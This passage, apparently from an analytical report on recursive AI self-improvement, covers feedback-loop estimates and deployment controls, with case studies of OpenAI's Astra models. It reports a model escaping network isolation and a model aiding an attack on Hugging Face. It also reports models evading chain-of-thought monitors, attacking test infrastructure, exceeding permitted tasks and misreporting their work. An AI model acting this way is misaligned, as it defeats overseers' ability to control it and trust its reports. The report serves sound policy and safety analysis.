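Anthropic has tried to test this kind of judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher was about to take an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A separate Claude instance, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whose step was better. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was rated better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

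Cunningham and colleagues list the 64 per cent among the best evidence for acceleration, but Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice was poor. On another 127 moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If Mythos Preview also scored 20 per cent there, its suggestions would be better overall than researchers' choices only if more than two thirds of those choices were poor. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still informative because both models were tested on the same moments.

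Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that chose what to measure and when to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy and voluntary, and concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

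People can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 trial, METR decided at random whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, but the developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

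Staff surveys are just as weak as evidence that AI is not yet doing much. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already mastered most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, given its size, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI fully automated it.

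Suppose, though, that the fourfold figure is right and applies to every part of a researcher's job. Researchers still have the same chips for their experiments. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's adjustment, and $\sigma$ is 1, effort rises by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. If progress is proportional to effort, software then improves about 1.6 times as fast. But if half of AI progress comes from more compute, as Forethought assumed, that half does not speed up, and AI as a whole progresses only about 1.3 times as fast. For a twofold speed-up, the same calculation gives about 1.1.

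The answer depends heavily on labour's weight:

| Weight of labour | Software progress if labour is 4 times as productive | All AI progress | Labour gain needed to double all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 27 times |
| One half | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 9 times |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 5 times |

Real estimates vary about as much. Anthropic has said that doubling overall progress in this way would take a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this. Its author thinks a 40-fold acceleration would much more than double the pace, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. He understands a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to put the figure at around eightfold.

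Part of the disagreement may be about what "four times as productive" means. The Redwood estimate is for serial acceleration, where each researcher works faster. This speedup is worth more than a proportional increase in the number of researchers, since some steps have to happen in order. A researcher who starts four projects at once instead of one might also report a fourfold gain, but would not finish any of them sooner.

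### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to estimate how close the loop is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. In this version, the feedback condition is

$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $r$ is the returns to research effort and $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training compute. Each time compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), the score rises by about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise it by the same amount as an equivalent increase in compute.

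One ECI point therefore takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, since 1/6.5 is 0.154. With $r$ at 1, research effort must also rise by 15 per cent to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, because ideas have become that much harder to find. So progress speeds up by itself only if each new point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, which scores one point more than Opus 4.7, would meet this condition if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

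The evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues take the productivity gain to be roughly zero at that time and fourfold now, as in the staff poll. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. In natural logarithms, $u$ is 0.087, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56, a little under 60 per cent of the strength required.

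This is a very rough number, as Cunningham and colleagues stress. The poll was about Mythos Preview while the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8, so the two don't quite match. More importantly, every input could be wrong by enough to matter:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop (threshold = 1) |
|---|---|
| Baseline: r = 1, 6.5 points, fourfold gain over 16 points | 0.56 |
| The gain was only twofold | 0.28 |
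| Fourfold for labour only, with labour's weight at one third | 0.19 |
| Twofold for labour only, with the same weight | 0.09 |
| 5 ECI points instead of 6.5 | 0.43 |
| 8 ECI points instead of 6.5 | 0.69 |
| r = 2.1 | 1.18 |
| r = 2.1, and fourfold for labour only | 0.39 |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points | 1.13 |

The baseline counts the fourfold gain in staff output as a fourfold gain in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research effort tends to rise by less, because labour is only one of its inputs. They also think fourfold is very likely too high even for staff output. With both corrections, the loop is much further from the threshold than it would be at 0.6.

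An $r$ of 2.1, the earlier figure based on efficiency growing tenfold a year, would have the opposite effect. With everything else at baseline, the loop crosses the threshold when $r$ is about 1.8, which corresponds to efficiency growing about sevenfold a year.

But $r$ could also be below 1, because OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute going to coding models implies that research effort has lately grown faster than threefold a year. If those models averaged 5 per cent of research spending and everything else grew threefold a year, effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year. With efficiency still tripling, $r$ would be 0.73 and the loop's strength 0.41. But a sudden rise in effort may take a while to affect efficiency, so an estimate from such a short period would probably be too low.

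The hardest assumption to defend is that every point raised productivity equally. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points probably raised productivity more than the average of the last 16. If the first 8 points added nothing and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last 8 would have raised productivity by 19 per cent, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Acceleration today depends more on what the next point will add than on the average over 18 months.

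Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate $u$ without relying on self-reported productivity. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the same model, or 0.15 to 0.3 in logarithms. Multiplying this range by AI labour's share of research spending gives $u$, provided that companies spend on each input what it is worth to them. With a share of 10 per cent, the loop's strength would be only 0.1 to 0.2. Even at the higher value, AI labour would have to make up just over half of research spending for the loop to reach the threshold.

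No developer publishes that share. OpenAI reports only that the top 10 per cent of its researchers by usage each use more than $7,000 of inference a day, at the prices it charges customers. The studies behind the 16 to 35 per cent are also out of date and used different tasks and generations of models. This method gives a much lower estimate than the staff poll, but it isn't clearly more reliable.

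Ramez Naam, a writer and technology investor, gives a similarly low estimate of the loop's strength in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), arguing that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The staff poll is compatible with this once it is corrected for labour's weight. A fourfold gain in labour leaves the loop about 5 times too weak, and a twofold gain about 11 times.

Chan and colleagues are more worried. They agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but say that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so they are interpreting the same calibration rather than adding new evidence. The calibration supports the claim that the loop is getting stronger, but whether it is close to the threshold depends on which row of the table is right.

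### Whether progress has sped up

If AI's work on research were already speeding up AI progress, capabilities should be rising faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal of such a speedup. Epoch AI finds that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen nearly twice as fast since early 2024 as they did before. But that change began a year before Claude Code existed, when Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was still tiny, so AI can't have caused it by writing developers' code.

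The trend has been steady since then. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the longer trend at 14 to 15 points a year. Over roughly the same period, AI went from helping with code to writing most of it.

Figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how a faster loop would affect the score. If efficiency triples each year, software adds about 7 points a year, since 6.5 times the natural logarithm of 3 is 7.1. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds another 9 or 10 points, for a total of 16 or 17. That is close to the actual rise. If software progress had been twice as fast, the score would have risen by about 24 points. However, there is little data on training compute since 2024, so software progress could have sped up while compute growth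 slowed, leaving the total about the same.

The scores of later models show no lasting change in the ECI trend after the release of Mythos Preview, which had briefly looked like a break from it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that Anthropic had made progress in two months that would normally take far longer, and asked whether a faster trend had begun. An unusually large training run could also produce such a leap, which would not recur unless compute kept growing as fast. The later scores seem to favour this explanation.

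Anthropic takes METR's measurements of task length as evidence that AI is improving faster. It says that the length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But these are mostly software tasks, on which developers have concentrated, so AI may have improved faster on them than on other tasks. METR says that Mythos Preview, whose task length it put at 16 hours or more, was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. If AI research started to accelerate after that, this measure would be slow to show it.

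Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, calls the process "lossy self-improvement". He thinks models do help to build their successors, but that friction eliminates much of the gain. His view fits the steady trend well. It also fits the AlphaEvolve result, where a large gain on one kernel produced only a small gain over the whole training run.

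The steady trend is weaker evidence about the most recent changes. Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's research in February 2026, and OpenAI's agents did not work more hours than its researchers until June. A model released in September had certainly been mostly designed, and had probably finished its main training run, before agents were doing this much work. Any effect on capabilities would first appear in models still in training that autumn.

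## How research and deployment feed each other

A developer can use a new model to develop its successor even if it has no customers, but it needs chips, which customers or investors have to pay for. Research and deployment therefore support each other, though some of the links between them take effect within days and others take years. A developer could go without some of these links for a long time before its research slowed.

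### Four paths

Internal deployment puts a new model to work on AI research almost as soon as it is ready, which speeds up development of the next model. If a developer stopped using AI in research altogether, progress would continue, because people would still have ideas and buy chips, but a better model would no longer make the next one arrive sooner. A rule that kept only the newest model out of research would be much weaker, because the previous model could continue the work and the feedback would be delayed by one generation.

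Customers see none of this, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate a large part of its research before outsiders noticed. A developer can also interrupt the loop at the training stage. *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation.

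Releasing a model brings in money, which buys compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures that put revenue growth at AI companies at around threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. But investors finance most of what these companies spend, so current revenue matters less than the revenue investors expect later. Those expectations can change within weeks of a new model's release, while the data centres that investors fund take far longer to build. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the essayist technologik quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on this danger. Amodei said he couldn't buy $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027, because the company would go bankrupt if growth came a year late or was fivefold instead of tenfold.

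If the money stopped, the developer could keep using its existing chips for as long as it could pay to run them, but progress would slow. On the figures used earlier, growth in training compute accounts for more than half of the yearly rise in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That part of the rise would be lost even if software kept improving as fast as before, which is unlikely without new chips for experiments.

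Use also produces data and reveals faults. Customers bring problems that a developer's staff would never think of, and technologik argues that only real-world use shows what a generation of models can and can't do. For AI research, however, Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies already have unmatched data and expertise on their own workflows. Internal use is also heavy, with tens of thousands of agents running at once, but nearly all of them do similar work on the same company's systems. They would be unlikely to expose a fault that appears only when a model reads Portuguese insurance contracts. Losing outside use would therefore probably hurt a developer's products more than its research models, although some faults would go unnoticed and might pass to the next generation.

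Finally, research reaches products as new models, after a delay the developer chooses. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that staff at both companies doubted whether they could safely release some of their models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the Axios report, describes the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. A developer that never released such models could keep selling its older ones, but it would lose customers and revenue once a rival offered something better.

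If companies keep their models internal, fewer improvements could also spread between them. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, the effect of a gain grew only because it passed between two companies. If secrecy ended that exchange, the effect would fade within each company. Secrecy is rarely that complete, because researchers change jobs and publish papers.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

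New models might also improve research much more than they improve products. Cunningham and colleagues split capability into a narrow part, $C_1$, which helps find algorithmic improvements, and a broad part, $C_2$, which raises economic output. Only $C_1$ feeds back into research, so the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration applies with $C_1$ in place of $C$. Research could then accelerate even if models got no better at law or nursing.

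Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on $\varepsilon_{C_2,A}$, the percentage gain in broad capability from one per cent more efficiency. The growth rate of broad capability is the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by this number. If the number falls as efficiency rises, it can cancel the acceleration. The condition for broad capability therefore has an extra term, the "superelasticity", which measures how fast $\varepsilon_{C_2,A}$ itself changes:

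$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3, for a total of 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency grow about 15 per cent faster but broad capability grow about 7 per cent more slowly. After ten doublings, efficiency is growing four times as fast as it was at the start, and broad capability half as fast. People inside the company would see explosive growth in research while customers saw the product improve more and more slowly.

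Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if larger training runs are enough for models to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of data holds the models back in practical work. In the near term, they consider self-sustaining acceleration more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. They admit that this clean division is a strong simplification, since skills that help with algorithms probably also help with other easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics.

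Recent results in mathematics fit that qualification. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Other mathematicians may not accept a proof, but they can at least check it, whereas a better way to run a hospital would take years to test.

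The gains could also spread suddenly to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a narrow system, optimizing only for a benchmark score, that discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would ease the data shortage that had kept the acceleration narrow, so years of weak economic effects would be poor evidence that later effects would also be weak.

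Economic effects are a weak measure of capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Slow adoption could explain this even if the models were already broadly capable. Consumers also seem to value AI chatbots at much more than the revenue companies earn from them.

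### When money strengthens the loop

Once greater capability raises revenue, the research loop also gains from money earned outside it. Cunningham and colleagues add economic output, $Y$, to their model, where $Y$ can be a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. They call the effect self-evident for a single company, because a developer with better models earns more and buys more chips, even if the wider economy has hardly changed.

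With training compute $T$, data $D$, experimental compute $E$ and inference compute for research $K$, algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself if

$$m\,\varepsilon_{\dot A,C} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{C,D}+\varepsilon_{C,T}\right) + m\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}\right) > 1, \qquad m = \frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}$$

The factor $m$ is the response of capability to efficiency, divided by $1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ to allow for ideas getting harder to find. The first term is the core loop. The second is the indirect economic loop, in which capability brings in money that buys training compute and data, and these raise capability again even if nobody improves an algorithm. The third is the direct economic loop, in which the money buys compute for research, which improves the algorithms and so raises capability.

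The formula assumes that one per cent more output adds one per cent to the rate at which compute and data accumulate. It also assumes that neither the self-feedback nor the indirect loop exceeds 1 on its own.

Invented values can show how the terms combine. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.6 per cent and the developer's budget by 0.25 per cent. One per cent more efficiency or training compute raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent more data raises it by 0.3 per cent. One per cent more experimental compute speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.6 per cent, and one per cent more inference compute speeds it up by 0.4 per cent. The self-feedback is 0.5, so $m$ = 0.5/0.5 = 1. The core loop is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, the indirect loop is 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.2, and the direct loop is 1 × 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.25. The three loops add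 up to 1.05, although each is below 1.

| Change to the example | Core | Indirect | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Budget responds half as strongly to capability | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.825 |
| Budget doesn't respond at all | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Developer uses no AI in research | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Core loop twice as strong, budget doesn't respond | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

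In the original example, a limit on release could stop the acceleration by reducing revenue. The budget's response would only have to fall from 0.25 to below about 0.22. If the core loop were twice as strong, even a complete ban on release would not stop the acceleration. Release controls would therefore have less effect on research as the core loop got stronger.

The core value of 0.6 is close to the rough calibration for 2026, but nobody has estimated the other two. Cunningham and colleagues leave the full condition to later work, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. A round that includes building a data centre can take years and may meet opposition. They cite a count of at least 20 US data centre projects cancelled after local protests in the first three months of 2026.

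Slower loops may still be more likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of doing so by itself, compared with 65 per cent for the loop through better chip technology and 80 per cent for the loop through producing more chips. If these judgements are roughly right, AI progress could still accelerate later through chip factories even if the software loop fizzles out.

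### Thirteen per cent of tasks

The three-term condition is a special case of a result by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They treat the economy as a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. They put the elasticities of these links into a matrix, whose dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the links together amplify growth. Growth keeps accelerating if the eigenvalue is above 1.

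*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the results for a wider audience. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, explosive growth would require automating only 13 per cent of tasks. Automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect rises so steeply because each round of growth sets off another. If each round is half as large as the one before, total growth is twice the first round, but at nine tenths it is ten times the first round.

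Returns to hardware research have historically diminished much less than in other sectors, so automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in the other sectors are automated. Output reaches infinity within six years, which in practice means that growth becomes extremely fast before the model stops applying.

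These low thresholds depend on how the model combines the work of AI and people. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to 1. Suppose AI does tasks with a weight of 13 per cent and its labour on them grows a millionfold. With $\sigma$ at 1, total output rises about sixfold and would keep rising if AI labour grew further. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, output can never rise by more than 15 per cent, because it is limited by the tasks that only people do.

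Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI. They reply that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They prove that this is possible, but they assume the required speed of automation rather than forecast it. The six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out. Even without them, an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the explosive phase. The 13 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that links between sectors matter than that explosive growth is near.

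### Could a developer keep its best systems inside?

technologik argues that people underestimate how much slow deployment will hold recursive improvement back. Training costs need an economic justification in the end, and real-world use is one of the main ways to provide it. Customers need time to pass legal checks, connect a model to old software and persuade their staff to use it. More capable AI may find ways round such obstacles, but those take time to put into practice as well. technologik gives the example of India's pharmaceutical industry in the 1990s, which found much cheaper ways to make drugs and still needed years of trial and regulatory work before it changed the market.

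Much of this concerns the economy rather than the research loop, and technologik separates the two. The essay accepts that AI will help models improve faster, but mainly doubts that society will change as quickly. Its best argument about the loop is financial. Cunningham and colleagues agree that if progress still depends on more compute, even minor frictions in deployment will slow revenue and therefore further growth.

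The opposing view is that slow adoption won't matter once AI can do AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) open their slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* with a passage that makes this claim. According to the passage, society could easily slow the use of AI in medicine or law, but automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems themselves. On this view, a developer with enough chips and money could keep its best systems in-house and continue its research.

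An AI company that stopped serving customers would have more compute for research at first. If half of its chips were serving customers, moving those chips to research would immediately double its research compute, a gain equal to seven months of growth at the recent pace of 3.3-fold a year. A rival that kept its customers and continued to grow at that pace would catch up in seven months.

Without revenue, the developer could continue only until its reserves ran out. If it had $100 billion and spent $50 billion a year, about what OpenAI has committed for compute in 2026, it could last two years. If spending tripled in the second year, the money would run out after 16 months. In the earlier example from Chan and colleagues, a tenfold speed-up took 17 or 29 months, depending on the starting pace. So a developer might finance a fast acceleration from its reserves but not a slow one. No developer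 has yet automated its research, which it would need to do before giving up its customers.

A developer would be more likely to withhold only its newest model and keep selling older ones than to withdraw completely. According to Yeni Şafak, people at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today describes a compromise under consideration in which customers would get access through business, scientific and mathematical applications, which would preserve some of the revenue. unwire.hk notes that neither company has made a formal decision.

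The same reports suggest release still matters to the companies financially. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* says several employees fear executives will put profit before safety when deciding what to release. Anthropic told Axios that it might hold models back even at a commercial cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The accounts of the internal debate come from unnamed sources, and neither company has tested how long its investors would support it without new products.

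Over a year or two, the claim that a rich developer could continue alone seems stronger, because investors already pay for most of the spending and older models would still earn money. Over a longer period, the argument about slow deployment becomes stronger, unless software progress by then needs little new compute.

A long delay to an important release would help test how much a developer's research depends on releasing models. If the developer kept raising money on similar terms and ordering as many chips, that would show its research depends little on release. Cunningham and colleagues call for a related measurement of how the cost of raising money changes with capability. To interpret either result, outsiders would need to know how the developer divides its compute between customers and research, since a company can hide a shortage of new chips for a while by moving chips from customers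 to research.

Developers could test whether the loop needs outside data by training two models that are identical except that one gets no customer data, then comparing them on research tasks. If the two did equally well, a developer that lost its customers would lose revenue but no data that its research needs. Whether the loop could continue without that revenue depends on how much progress researchers can make with a fixed stock of chips, which the randomised trials of labour and compute described earlier could measure.

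## What control over release reaches

Developers and governments restrict releases to stop outsiders from misusing a model and to protect outsiders from its mistakes. Many of these restrictions are designed for models with outside users, and a model working only in the research loop has none. Holding back a model may eventually slow the developer's research by reducing its revenue, but that is a side effect.

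### The parts of deployment control

Control normally begins with tests between training and release. Capability tests show how much harm a malicious user could do with the model, for instance whether it can find unknown security flaws. Alignment tests address the risk that the model will exceed its instructions on its own, so testers give it chances to cheat or get around a restriction. These tests prevent harm only if the developer is willing to delay the release over a bad result.

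Good results on alignment tests are limited evidence of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to explain that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in deployment.

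Many developers stage access to a model, giving it to a few vetted organisations before the public. This limits how many people can misuse the model while its weaknesses are still unknown, and gives security teams time to fix flaws that it could help attackers find. The restriction starts on the first day of release and can last for days or months.

Refusals and filters act on each request. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers and can block them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's training, so filters remain important.

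Monitoring covers a longer stretch of activity, because requests that each look harmless can be dangerous together. It can catch a malicious user or a model that acts without authorisation. OpenAI's monitors check Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), and can stop a task. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT may ask the user to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the API (the interface developers use to connect their own software) stops.

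A developer can withdraw a model if a serious fault appears after release, but only while the developer controls the servers that run it. Once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

### The same measures inside the developer

| Measure | When it acts on a released model | If only the developer uses the model |
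|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Between training and release | The tests work unchanged, but the developer decides whether internal use waits for the results |
| Staged access | At the start of release | Does not apply, though the developer can limit which staff and agents use the model |
| Trained refusals | At each request | Unchanged if staff use the same version of the model |
| Filters | At each request | Only if the developer chooses |
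| Monitoring | During use | Only if the developer chooses |
| Withdrawal | After a fault appears | Only if the developer chooses to switch the model off |

AI developers' staff often use a different version of a model from the one released to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request and use for their own research. An internal model may also have powers that no customer's copy has, such as permission to change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Testing the public version may therefore provide little information about the risks of the internal one.

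An internal model can also change without any event that would prompt new tests. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer can keep training it on company data, connect it to more tools and split it into variants for different jobs. With a released model, the developer has a reason to make changes in distinct versions, because customers who build software on the model want it to stay the same.

Some controls may work better inside a company, because the developer knows who the users are and can switch a model off without breaking a contract. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deactivation stops a model from doing further harm, but it doesn't remove the code the model wrote or the training data it generated, both of which a successor may already contain.

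Even if a developer applied every public safeguard to its own staff, the research loop would hardly slow down. A request to make training code run faster is legitimate, so the model would not refuse it, filters would not block it, and monitors for unauthorised actions would not flag it. These safeguards can make individual uses safer, but the risk from the loop also comes from thousands of permitted uses that together produce a more capable model.

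### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

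OpenAI placed its first controls on its own use of Astra. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. By the release, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Kwon and Casper wrote in January that internal systems had fewer safeguards than public ones. That gap was much smaller for Astra, but OpenAI imposed these controls under its own policy, which it could change.

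On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, the model built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened an HTML file. OpenAI therefore trained the public version to refuse advanced cybersecurity work. It gave a small group of testers access to those functions and planned to offer them later through a defensive security programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

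OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced on 3 September that the release was starting with a limited set of organisations and would extend to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days". Safety was one reason for the delay, but the company also needed more computing power before it could offer Astra more widely, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which relays a Financial Times report. The lasting restriction on cyber functions is therefore a clearer example of deployment control than the first few days of limited access.

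OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards worked was mixed. OpenAI built a test from hard hacking tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. (The launch page gives 48 per cent for Sol in what seems to be a similar test.) But Astra had become harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage.

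The restrictions on Astra's release did not determine when OpenAI trained Astra's successors. OpenAI had paused a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra while it secured the training environment. It restarted the run on 28 August, six days before it first released Astra to customers.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the release on 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

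Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work. Jain added that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that fails this standard could presumably still be acceptable for some internal work, though Jain didn't say whether OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra that way.

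The decision protected users from this model, but OpenAI continued to release others. The next day, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on a cheaper model from the same generation. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), paying users and API customers got it the same day, so this time no group of outside organisations had to try it first.

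Seven weeks is shorter than a final training run, which can take three months or more. If GPT-6.2 Astra needed such a run, OpenAI must have started it before shelving GPT-6.1. Alternatively, OpenAI may have built GPT-6.2 Astra from a model it already had. A developer that shelves a release can still keep the base model (the result of the main training run) and repeat only the later training. If the fault came from that later training, the developer loses weeks of work instead of months.

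OpenAI did interrupt training during this period, but it did so because an internal model had escaped its network isolation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would not by itself have stopped that training.

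GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra, the last model OpenAI had released. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the complaints about GPT-6.1, which was shelved, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much worse that model was. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

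GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, one of the capabilities its Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI says it responded by increasing monitoring and checking alignment, but thezvi doubts these steps would be enough "if it mattered most". Limiting the release of such a model would do little to limit its use inside OpenAI, where researchers can work with it before customers do. It could still stop other companies from using the model to speed up their own research.

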